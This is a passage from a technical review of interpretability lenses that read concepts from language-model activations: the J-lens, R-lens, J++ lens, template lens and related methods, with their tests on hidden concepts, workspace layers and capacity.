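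A plausible reason is that a lens measuring only the effect on the next word would tend to miss concepts that come up later. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", for example, it retrieves basketball at the token "Jordan", before the text shows whether his sport is relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well appear soon.

However, the test may understate how useful the present-only variant is. The test counts an intermediate concept as found if it appears at any layer, and concepts often persist into the late layers, where the logit lens works well. When Gurnee and colleagues inspected the readouts by eye, they found that even this variant was better than the logit lens at earlier layers. Correcting for the change in directions between layers therefore seems to help too.

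### Jacobians for one relation

Averaging Jacobians was not new, but earlier work averaged over a much narrower set of contexts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models get from a subject to a fact about it, for example from Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let *s* be the activation at the last token of the subject, and *o* the last layer's activation at the position where the model predicts the answer. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they computed the Jacobian of *o* with respect to *s* on eight examples and took the average, *W*. They then approximated the model's computation as

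*o* ≈ *βWs* + *b*.

The vector *b* is the average of *o* − *Ws* over the examples, with each example's own Jacobian in place of *W*. *W* tends to underestimate how far *o* moves when the subject changes, so *β* is greater than 1 to correct for this.

Hernandez and colleagues tested this approximation on 47 relations, mostly with GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For 48% of the relations, it gave the same answer as the model for more than half of the subjects. It did better than both the logit lens and a linear regression on eight examples, although eight is very few for fitting a matrix with millions of entries. For the chief executives of companies, it matched the model at most 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. They suggest that the model retrieves such names through a more complicated, nonlinear process that may involve several layers.

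The same formula can be used as a lens for one kind of fact. When applied to the activations for "Bill Bradley was a", the map for "plays the sport" yields "basketball" and the map for university attendance yields "Princeton", though neither word is in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues also tested the lens on prompts that repeated a falsehood, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the fact. GPT-J's top prediction was correct in only 2% of cases, compared with 54% for the lens, so the true answer was often available in the activations even when the model repeated the false one.

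The J-lens doesn't require anyone to choose a relation first. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) points out two further differences. The J-lens averages over many output positions instead of one, and it leaves out the constant *b*. Without *b*, *β* isn't needed either, because it would only multiply all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change their order.

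Leaving out *b* has an advantage for a general lens because a constant adds the same contribution to every readout, whatever the activation contains. Rohweder and colleagues note that in the relation formula, unless *β* is large enough, the constant can dominate and give nearly the same answer for every subject. Even the relation formula doesn't always need the constant. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), the average Jacobian without *b* predicted word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7B nearly as well as the full formula, though that result doesn't extend to every kind of fact.

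A general lens does not capture the specific question being asked. To study this, Rohweder and colleagues built an intermediate version, the entity lens, which averages Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries or people, always in the prompt "… is known for". They tested it on 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B. The higher the entity lens ranked the model's answers for a relation, the more often a relation-specific map agreed with the model (rank correlation 0.74), even though the entity lens had no information about the relation. They conclude that whether a fact is linearly readable depends largely on how prominently the subject's activation already carries it.

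They also let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often it mentioned the relevant fact. Across 14 relations, facts that the model mentioned more often tended to rank higher in the lens, with a correlation of 0.57. For example, a city's country came up in 96% of the texts and was among the lens's top five tokens in 71% of cases, while a person's father came up in 11% of the texts and was among the top five in 1% of cases. This supports interpreting such a lens as a measure of what the model is disposed to say.

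A concept's absence from the J-lens's top tokens doesn't mean that the activation lacks the information. For example, a relation-specific map predicted the gender associated with first names much better than the entity lens's scores would suggest. Few names are known for their gender, but a map that only has to choose between two answers can still find it.

### Exact linear maps for one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) takes the opposite approach and does no averaging. It represents a model's entire computation on one input as a set of matrices, one per input token. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding up the results gives the model's final vector almost exactly. In tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³.

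This works because every main operation in these models has the form *A*(*x*)*x*, where the matrix *A*(*x*) depends on the input. Golden computes *A*(*x*) during the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. This means holding fixed the attention weights, the divisor in the rescaling, and the factors in the MLP blocks that control how much of each value passes through. The result is called the detached Jacobian.

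The MLP blocks of some models use the function *f*(*x*) = *x*·*σ*(*x*), where *σ* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At *x* = 2, *σ* is 0.881 and *f* is 1.762. Holding *σ* fixed gives a slope of 0.881, and multiplying that slope by *x* gives *f* exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and multiplying it by *x* gives 2.182. But the ordinary derivative better predicts the effect of a small change in *x*. If *x* rises to 2.1, *f* rises by 0.109. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.109, and the fixed slope predicts 0.088.

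The detached Jacobian accounts for the output the model actually produced, while the ordinary Jacobian, which the J-lens uses, describes how the output would respond to a small change. Multiplying an activation by the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reconstruct the model's output, even for a single text. The frozen-attention variant of the J-lens partly follows the detached approach by holding the attention weights fixed.

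To interpret his matrices, Golden breaks each one into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix connects them. A few pairs account for most of the computation, and many of the directions decode to recognizable words. In the paper's first version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" yields output directions related to the Golden Gate Bridge, which the prompt doesn't name. But "Golden Gate Bridge" is also a natural way to continue the sentence, so this isn't clear evidence of a hidden step.

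The matrices are exact only for the input on which Golden computed them, and not for even very similar inputs. Each new prompt requires a new calculation, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on a model with 3 billion parameters. The directions also change with each calculation, so there is no fixed vector for "spider" to look for across prompts. The J-lens provides such a vector, but it doesn't describe any single text exactly. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They don't regard this as a defect, because they designed the lens to find concepts the model could put into words, not to predict the next token.

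## What the readouts find, in which layers, and how much they hold

To test whether a lens finds hidden concepts, researchers need prompts whose hidden concept they already know. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Each hidden concept has a single-token name, and the team chose in advance the position where they would look for it.

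The table describes the six sets and shows how much the J-lens outperformed the logit lens on each. Most of the examples come from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which introduces a variant of the J-lens and tests it on similar prompts.

| Prompt set | Example | Hidden concept | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars | Modest |
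| Association | A passage about someone who can't buy groceries without strangers pointing | fame | Modest |
| Multilingual | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small | Substantial |
| Order of operations | An arithmetic expression with several steps | A partial result | Substantial |
| Poetry | The first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | Substantial |
| Typos | A sentence containing "resturant" | restaurant | Substantial |

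### Recovering known concepts

A lens recovers a concept at *k* if the concept is among its top *k* tokens at any layer, and pass@*k* is the fraction of concepts it recovers. To get a single score, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@*k* against log *k* and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1. On a logarithmic scale, going from *k* = 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. If a lens recovered 40% of concepts at *k* = 1, 70% at 10 and 90% at 100, it would score about 0.68 over that range.

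The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. On association and poetry, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. The readout position in those sets is a period or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the hidden concept, so training a lens to predict the next token does little to make it show that concept.

These scores understate the J-lens's advantage in the middle of the model. On the planet prompt, both lenses get full credit for "Mars". The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but in layers before about 58% of the model's depth it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The difference is clearest on two other prompts, one containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and the other a face drawn in text characters. On both, the logit lens gives mostly noise at every depth,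 while the J-lens gives a coherent series of concepts.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted the combinations of layer and position in each prompt at which the concept was among the J-lens's top ten tokens, so the count rises each time the lens finds the concept again. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the average count was about 19, and the averages for individual prompt sets ranged from 5 for association to 40 for multilingual prompts. Longer prompts have more positions to count, so the differences between sets don't only reflect how easy the concepts are to read.

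### Why the J-lens predicts the next token badly

The J-lens averages over contexts and counts later positions, which helps it find "Mars" but makes it worse than the other two lenses at predicting the next token. At a middle layer, the activation may contain "Mars" before the later layers work out "red". Predicting "red" from that activation requires accounting for that later step, which averaging over contexts dilutes. Counting later positions also makes words that are likely to appear eventually compete with the next word.

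Later positions seem to be the smaller part of the explanation, at least in Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues counted back from the last layer to see how many consecutive layers had the actual next token as the lens's top token. The average was 0.94 layers. When they rebuilt the lens using only each position's effect on itself, the average rose to 1.00 and the number of recovered concepts fell from 18.7 to 17.1.

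*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at recovering GPT-2's next token, at all 11 layers tested. Correcting for a bias toward frequent tokens didn't change the comparison. The J-lens also does badly on this measure in Sonnet 4.5, where it finds hidden concepts well, so the result doesn't show that it misses hidden concepts in GPT-2.

### Concepts held during an unrelated task

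In the six prompt sets, the hidden concept usually helps the model decide what to write. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for concepts unrelated to the text the model was writing. They told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and read the J-lens at the "ook" in "crookedly". "Orange" was the top token across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. Some layers gave words for the act of concentrating, such as "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", which completes "crookedly".

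When the model was instructed to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the readout at "ook" went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", and then to "seven" in later layers. These are the steps of the calculation in the right order, and the model wrote none of them. In a third task, the model had to count the characters in each line of a passage without writing the count. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout included "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43.

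Gurnee and colleagues tested how reliable this was by running many trials on several Claude models. For the fruit and arithmetic tasks, they counted a trial as positive if the target was the top token at any layer and position in the copied text. Without an instruction, almost no trials were positive. When the model was told to concentrate on the target, a substantial share were positive, and the share was higher in larger models. When the model was told that the target was irrelevant to the task, the share was much lower but still above zero.

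However, most of the effect of "concentrate on" may come from simply naming the topic. The target appeared in the readout almost as often when the prompt mentioned it without any instruction. Telling the model not to think about the target made it appear no less often than mentioning it did. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people who try to suppress a thought have it more often. In some cases where suppression failed, "damn" appeared in the readout next to the target.

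The better evidence that instructions control these concepts is that, in every model, calling the target irrelevant reduced its rate well below the rate from merely mentioning it. Both prompts name the target, so priming can't explain the difference. The control is still sensitive to wording. On the counting task, 14% to 56% of the numbers at the top of Opus 4.5's readout were correct, depending on the instruction's phrasing.

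### Splitting an activation into J-lens vectors

A ranked list doesn't show how many separate concepts an activation contains. If it contains "spider", then "spiders", "Spider" and "web" may all score high because their J-lens vectors point in similar directions. To get a less repetitive inventory, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ

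The weights *a* can't be negative, and *k* is small. This is called sparse decomposition. Trying every set of *k* vectors would take far too long, so the method uses gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one vector at a time. It picks the vector with the largest inner product with the unexplained part of *h*, adjusts the weights of all the chosen vectors to improve the fit, and repeats until it has *k* vectors.

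Suppose the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "web" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example of interference. The activation (2.6, 0.8) has inner products of 2.6 with "spider" and 2.2 with "web", so the two words get similar scores. Gradient pursuit picks "spider" first, which leaves (0, 0.8) unexplained, and then picks "web". It then adjusts the weights to 2 for "spider" and 1 for "web", which reproduces the activation exactly.

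This answer isn't unique. If the vocabulary also contains "silk", with the vector (0.8, 0.6), then 1.53 units of "spider" and 1.33 of "silk" give the same activation. Gradient pursuit picks "web" only because "web" has the larger inner product with what was left after the first choice. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are always many ways to write an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors. Limiting *k* rules out most of them but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the concepts the model uses. For instance, in the arithmetic prompt with intermediate values 21 and 42, the algorithm sometimes selected 26 or 29 at layers where 21 was still forming.

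For a fixed *k*, the J-space is the set of all sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. It is a union of cones, one for each choice of *k* vectors. It isn't a linear subspace, because adding two of its members can give a vector that needs more than *k* J-lens vectors. *k* has to be limited because the J-lens vectors together typically span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of *k* somewhat arbitrary and usually keep it at 25 or below.

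The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing two J-spaces, for example from different versions of the lens, by measuring how far the model's activations lie from each and taking the root-mean-square difference between the two distances. By this measure, two J-spaces can be close even if they share no vectors.

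### What stays outside the J-space

Splitting activations in this way shows that an instruction can change the readout without changing much else. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They ran similar tests on verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts for each property. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. They also built a probe for each property and removed the probe's J-space component, so that it measured only what lay outside the J-space. The instruction moved this probe by no more than about one standard deviation, while texts that really had the property moved it by three to six.

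A word such as "python" in the readout can therefore come from an instruction rather than from the text. The readout can also miss a property of the text. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list.

Whether a property appears in the readout can also depend on the question that comes before the text. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. Words for "adjective" appeared at three positions when the question was which part of speech would come next, but at none when the task was only to predict the next word. In the second case, the model still correctly continued with the adjective "unacceptable".

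### How many concepts fit

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by adding vectors to the decomposition until the next one improved the fit less than a vector from an equally large set of random directions would. In Sonnet 4.5, this number was near zero in the first third of the layers and then leveled off at a median of about 25. The J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the activations' variance than the same number of random directions did. For scale, a J-space component of length 3 in an activation of length 10 accounts for 9% of the squared length.

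Most of what the activations contain must therefore be something else. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions, give some idea of what. Among features that don't mainly trigger the next token, at most about 15% were closely aligned with a few J-lens vectors. The rest were largely for syntax and bookkeeping, such as one that responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

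Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several vectors can together express one idea. For a more practical measure, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and read the J-lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in at least one workspace layer. These are the middle layers, where abstract concepts appear in the readouts.

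When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at a time across layers. This number didn't grow as the list went on, because earlier words dropped out. A single layer held one or two, so much of the apparent capacity of six comes from different layers containing different words.

Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a list from one category, it contained nearly all 80 words, including those the model had not yet read. The model seems to represent the category, and the lens lists its members, so this result shouldn't be treated as a memory for 80 words. When the list switched from animals to colors, a single color word removed most of the animals from the readout. Within a category, words stayed in the readout long after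 the model had read them, so the animals disappeared because the subject changed, not because time had passed.

A limit of six words at one position does not restrict what the model can recall from the list, because attention gives it access to earlier positions.

Two topics can share a position fairly easily, but a calculation tends to exclude other content from the positions where it appears. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about citrus fruits and farm animals together while copying the sentence about the painting. At positions where one topic was in the top ten, the other was also there 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they didn't affect each other. When they replaced the farm animals with the calculation 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer shared a position only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. In one example, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the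 answer at "on". The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task.

### The workspace layers

All of these results depend on the layer. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. They call the layers before this band sensory. They call the layers after it motor, because the last few mostly represent the token the model is about to produce. Several measurements support these boundaries.

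One analysis compares how the J-lens vectors are arranged at different layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how similar every pair of vectors was, for example those for "spider" and "ant", or for "spider" and "France". They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how closely these similarities matched between two layers. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so two layers can score high even if they use different directions for the same words. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle stretch, and a few layers at the end.

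Another measurement, excess kurtosis, indicates how often a distribution produces extreme values compared with a normal distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. A readout has high excess kurtosis if a few tokens score far above all the others. In Sonnet 4.5, excess kurtosis was near zero for the first third of the layers, rose at the start of the middle block, and dropped in the last few layers.

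Concepts should also persist from one token to the next if they describe the broader context. Gurnee and colleagues checked how often the same token stayed at the top of the readout at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. In the early layers, this happened hardly more often than in the shuffled order. Persistence rose sharply around the same depth as the kurtosis, peaked in the middle layers, and fell again at the end, where the top token has to change with each new prediction. The J-lens's accuracy at predicting the next token rose sharply in those last few layers.

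Most of the variation among the early J-lens vectors also lies in a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. This fraction rises steeply at the start of the workspace layers. Because the early vectors vary along so few dimensions, the lens has little to distinguish one token from another, which helps explain why its early readouts are so poor.

The percentages give only approximate boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues analyzed 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and found more gradual changes in some models. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports four or five bands instead of three in Qwen3.6-27B, another Alibaba model. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the upper boundary partly after seeing the results, and next-token predictions sometimes appear below it. Researchers can avoid the uncertain boundaries by using layers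 away from them. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses the J-lens two-thirds of the way through each of its three models, for example at layer 40 of 60.

### Are the early layers empty?

These measurements all rely on the J-lens, so they can't show whether the first third of the model lacks concepts that it could put into words or whether the lens just can't read them. An experiment that didn't need the lens gives some evidence that the lower boundary reflects a real change in the model. Activations for an ambiguous word began to settle on one of its two meanings about 38% of the way through the model. But that doesn't rule out readable concepts at earlier layers.

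Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the lens could fail there. Let *f* be the function that turns an activation *h* into the average of the final activations at its own and later positions. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

E[*J*(*h*)] = Cov(*f*(*h*), *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹

where *J*(*h*) is the Jacobian of *f* at *h*. The left side is the average Jacobian, which the J-lens uses. The right side is the matrix that linear regression would find, so in this case the J-lens would also be the best linear predictor of *f*, apart from a constant.

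The linear approximation can be wrong because the activations don't follow a normal distribution, or because *f* is too curved for any linear map to approximate well. For example, if *f*(*h*) = *h*³ and *h* is a single number with a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3, but a line with that slope leaves 40% of the variance in *f* unexplained. If *h* is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 and the regression slope is 0.6. In Qwen3-8B, both kinds of error were larger at layers further from the output.

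This makes it plausible that the lens would misread early layers even if they contained recognizable concepts, but it doesn't show that they contain any. It also measures the J-lens against the best linear predictor, but a better predictor can be worse at finding concepts, as the tuned lens shows.

More direct evidence comes from the R-lens, which changes how the backward pass handles some of the model's operations to reduce accumulated errors. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives the example of asking for the capital of the country where sushi originated. At the word "sushi", the R-lens finds "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't find it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, but the J-lens never ranks it in the top thousand.

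In most of the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for hidden concepts from the first half of the layers also reduced accuracy on two-hop questions more than removing the J-lens directions did. So the early layers of at least these models contain some information about hidden concepts. That information may be mainly simple associations with the current word, such as Japan with sushi, and concepts that depend on more of the context may form later. The tests used open models, so the results may not apply to Sonnet 4.5.

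### Readouts that make no sense

Many early J-lens readouts are nonsense. Examples from the same post include rows of asterisks, the fragment "zinho", and half of the Chinese word for "awkward". The R-lens produces far fewer of these, which suggests that many are J-lens errors rather than thoughts that people fail to understand.

Some readouts in the workspace layers also make no sense, though Gurnee and colleagues say that most there are interpretable. They don't know whether the exceptions are noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts with no single-token name, or meaningful content that they failed to recognize. They also haven't measured how common these readouts are, so there is no error rate to use when judging an unexpected readout.

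Even a sensible readout doesn't show how its concepts are related. The lens may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" when the model is representing the fact that spiders have eight legs, but it would give the same list if the model represented the three concepts without connecting them.

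## Refinements for noisy layers and multi-token concepts

Some of the J-lens's bad readouts come from the way it averages derivatives over the corpus. Every source position counts equally, including some whose derivatives are noisy enough to distort the whole matrix. Even a perfectly estimated J-lens would show only a fragment of a concept whose name takes several tokens, because each of its vectors belongs to one token. On a question whose hidden step is photosynthesis, for example, its closest readout is "phot".

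### The R-lens

Computing the J-lens for an early layer requires backpropagating through almost the whole model, and errors can compound across layers. If each layer overstated an effect by 5%, the result would be 28% too large after five layers and more than four times too large after 30. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tries to reduce such errors with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an output score among the parts of the network that produced it. LRP passes the score backward one layer at a time, sharing it among each layer's inputs, and unlike ordinary derivatives, it keeps the total the same.

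The R-lens follows the same recipe as the J-lens but changes the backward pass in three places:

- Before each block, the model divides the activation by its overall size, so doubling the activation leaves the result unchanged. The derivative along the activation itself is therefore zero, as if the activation had contributed nothing. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which keeps the contribution.
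- For the function *x*·*σ*(*x*) in the MLP blocks, the R-lens holds *σ* fixed, as Golden's detached Jacobian does.
- Many MLP blocks multiply two numbers, one of which acts as a gate for the other. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 4. Multiplying each by its derivative gives 12, so together they get credit for 24, twice their actual product. The R-lens halves both derivatives.

This leaves the model's output unchanged and adds negligible computation. Unlike the detached Jacobian, the R-lens lets the attention weights vary and averages over many texts.

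The R-lens needs further changes for mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The R-lens treats the router's weights as constants. Some of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token, and the R-lens multiplies its output by a constant to give it more influence. The researchers tried several values for this constant, whereas the J-lens has no such setting to tune, which may account for some of the R-lens's lead on these models.

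They tested both lenses on five of the six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used, leaving out arithmetic. For two-hop and multilingual prompts, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They measured pass@10 at each layer and averaged the results, so a lens scores higher if it finds the concept early and keeps finding it in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues instead gave full credit for finding a concept at any layer.

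The R-lens outperformed the J-lens on all but two models, both in the first half of the layers and overall. It had no advantage on the smallest mixture-of-experts model or the smallest dense model (dense models use all their parameters for every token). Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

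On "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens finds "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens finds it at layer 20. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, but the J-lens never finds it at that position. In a prompt that briefly mentions Albert Einstein, "physicists" is among the R-lens's top ten tokens around layers 6 to 17 and never among the J-lens's. Such complete misses are unusual because most concepts are still present in later layers, where the J-lens also finds them. The R-lens is therefore more useful for learning at which layer a concept appears than whether it appears at all.

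To estimate how early a lens could find a concept, the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and found the earliest layer at which a probe was at least 99% accurate. Concepts appeared much closer to this layer in the R-lens than in the J-lens. But this layer isn't a firm limit, since the R-lens found landmarks even earlier. The probe also has an easier task, because it chooses among ten options while a lens ranks a whole vocabulary.

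The ablation experiment that found R-lens directions mattered more than J-lens directions used 30 two-hop questions. The researchers removed the hidden concept's direction at the second-to-last token of each prompt. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, graded them. Removing the R-lens direction also did much more harm than removing the logit lens direction, and the results were similar when the edit covered all layers. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers.

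The fixed slopes may help explain this result, because ablation removes a contribution entirely. A fixed slope can predict the effect of that better than an ordinary derivative, which describes a tiny change. In the earlier example of *x*·*σ*(*x*), the fixed slope reproduced the whole output, while the ordinary derivative overstated it. However, removing a larger part of an activation also does more general damage, so the comparison would be stronger with a control that matched the size of the removals.

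### The J++ lens

The R-lens changes how each position's derivatives are computed but still gives every position equal weight. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a lens that also changes the weights. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines them as

*J* = *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + …

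where *J*₁, *J*₂ and so on are the cluster Jacobians and the weights *w* are learned. The ordinary J-lens corresponds to weighting each cluster by its share of the positions.

A small share of bad positions can greatly distort an equally weighted average. Suppose that strengthening some direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 at 90% of positions, but that noisy derivatives at the other 10% give −20. The average is −1.1, so in the lens this direction would count as evidence against "spider". If the noisy positions form their own cluster, setting that cluster's weight to zero restores the value of 1. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the main effect of the learned weights is to discard the clusters that produce poor readouts.

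Gurnee and colleagues found that leaving out extreme values or the first few tokens of each text made little difference. If discarding clusters works better, the noisy positions may share some property other than extreme values or being early in the text.

The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters spurious tokens out of the finished readout. The filter doesn't correct the underlying directions, and it would hide a filtered token even in a text where that token was meaningful.

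After the clusters are combined, the same matrix applies to every activation at a layer. A separate matrix for each cluster might fit the model's computation more closely, but a token such as "spider" would then have a different direction in each cluster. With one matrix, each token has a single direction per layer, so the J++ lens can replace the J-lens in existing experiments, including edits.

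In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present this as an early result. Because the J++ lens's weights are learned, their training objective also matters. The tuned lens skips ahead to the answer because it is trained to predict the output. The J++ lens has much less room to do this than a lens with a whole trained matrix, because its few weights per layer can only rescale Jacobians that come from the model itself.

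Because the logit lens has so many versions, results from different sets of prompts are hard to compare. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a family of lenses descended from it and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark built for such lenses.

### The template lens

Reducing noise doesn't help with words like "photosynthesis" that have no single token in the vocabulary, and it isn't obvious how to extend the J-lens to them. The probability of a multi-token word depends on the model first producing its opening tokens, so a single backward pass from one position can't measure it.

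Gurnee and colleagues get around this with the template lens, which uses averages of activations instead of derivatives. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one. Each passage stops just before the word would naturally come next and never contains it. The passages for a word vary in topic and style, so that the word is the main thing they have in common. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position, which gives a mean vector *μ*_w for the word *w*. The template for *w* is

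*t*_w = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ*_w − *μ*).

Subtracting *μ*, the mean for the other words, removes what all the passages share. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each entry of the activations varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, a step called whitening, reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot for other reasons. Adding *λI*, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to Σ keeps the inverse stable when some directions hardly vary.

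Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. If the mean for "photosynthesis" differs from the others by (3, 1), the template is (0.03, 1), ignoring *λ*. The first entry differs more on average, but a difference of 3 is small compared with its standard deviation of 10, so it is only weak evidence that the word is coming. Under the assumptions of linear discriminant analysis, the template is the direction that best separates passages leading to the word from the rest.

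Stein's lemma, which links the J-lens to linear regression, also links it to the template. Let *g*(*h*) be the probability that the model continues with *w*, given the activation *h*. If the activations follow a normal distribution, then

E[∇*g*(*h*)] = Σ⁻¹E[*g*(*h*)(*h* − *μ*)].

The gradient ∇*g* measures how small changes in *h* would change this probability. Its average, on the left, is close to what the J-lens computes for a single-token word. If *g* is 1 for passages that lead to *w* and 0 for all others, and *p* is the share of passages that lead to *w*, then the right side is *p*Σ⁻¹(*μ*_w − *μ*). This is *p* times the template, apart from *λ*. An average of activations can therefore substitute for an average of derivatives, however many tokens the word has.

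The match is approximate. Activations don't follow a normal distribution, and the next word depends on earlier positions as well as on *h*. The J-lens also differentiates the final activation rather than the output probabilities. It includes effects on later positions, whereas each template is about the next word.

Researchers can read and edit concepts with templates, much as they do with J-lens vectors. For example, when asked the nationality of the person who wrote *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, without Tchaikovsky being named, the model correctly answers "Russian". Swapping the amounts of the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates in its activations changes the answer to "German", and the reverse swap works on a question about Beethoven. The same edit fails with the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names.

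Gurnee and colleagues tested this more widely on 126 questions whose hidden concepts had names of one to four tokens. The J-lens usually ranked single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as names got longer. Averaging its scores over all the tokens in a name didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps showed the same pattern on 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of which had multi-token names. A swap counted as successful if the model gave the answer for the new concept.

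For single-token concepts, neither lens was clearly better. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and modestly better at swaps on these questions, but the reverse was true on an earlier set of 50. This makes the template lens's advantage on longer names more convincing, because that advantage doesn't seem to come from a generally stronger method.

The template lens has three main faults. It sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to both methods fitting a linear predictor of the model's output without measuring cause and effect. The template lens is also unreliable at the last layer. When the model was about to write a word on the list in a transcript, that word was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time. Finally, a few words often rank near the top of readouts on unrelated texts. Removing them from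 the list works well, but Gurnee and colleagues don't consider it a principled solution.

The method also requires someone to choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. At 300 runs per word, the full list would take 3.8 million runs.

Researchers could test whether a longer list still adds anything by using a one-sided version of the distance that Gurnee and colleagues define between J-spaces. The one-sided version counts only the activations that one list fits worse than the other. Adding words can only improve the fit, so if thousands of new phrases hardly reduced the distances, the list would be nearly complete for practical purposes.

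### The oracle lens

The number of possible phrases grows too quickly with their length for listing them all in advance to be practical, so the oracle lens generates phrases for each activation. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 by training two additional models. The reconstructor learns from existing templates to turn any phrase into a template vector. The oracle takes an activation and generates phrases that might describe it. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, is close to the activation.

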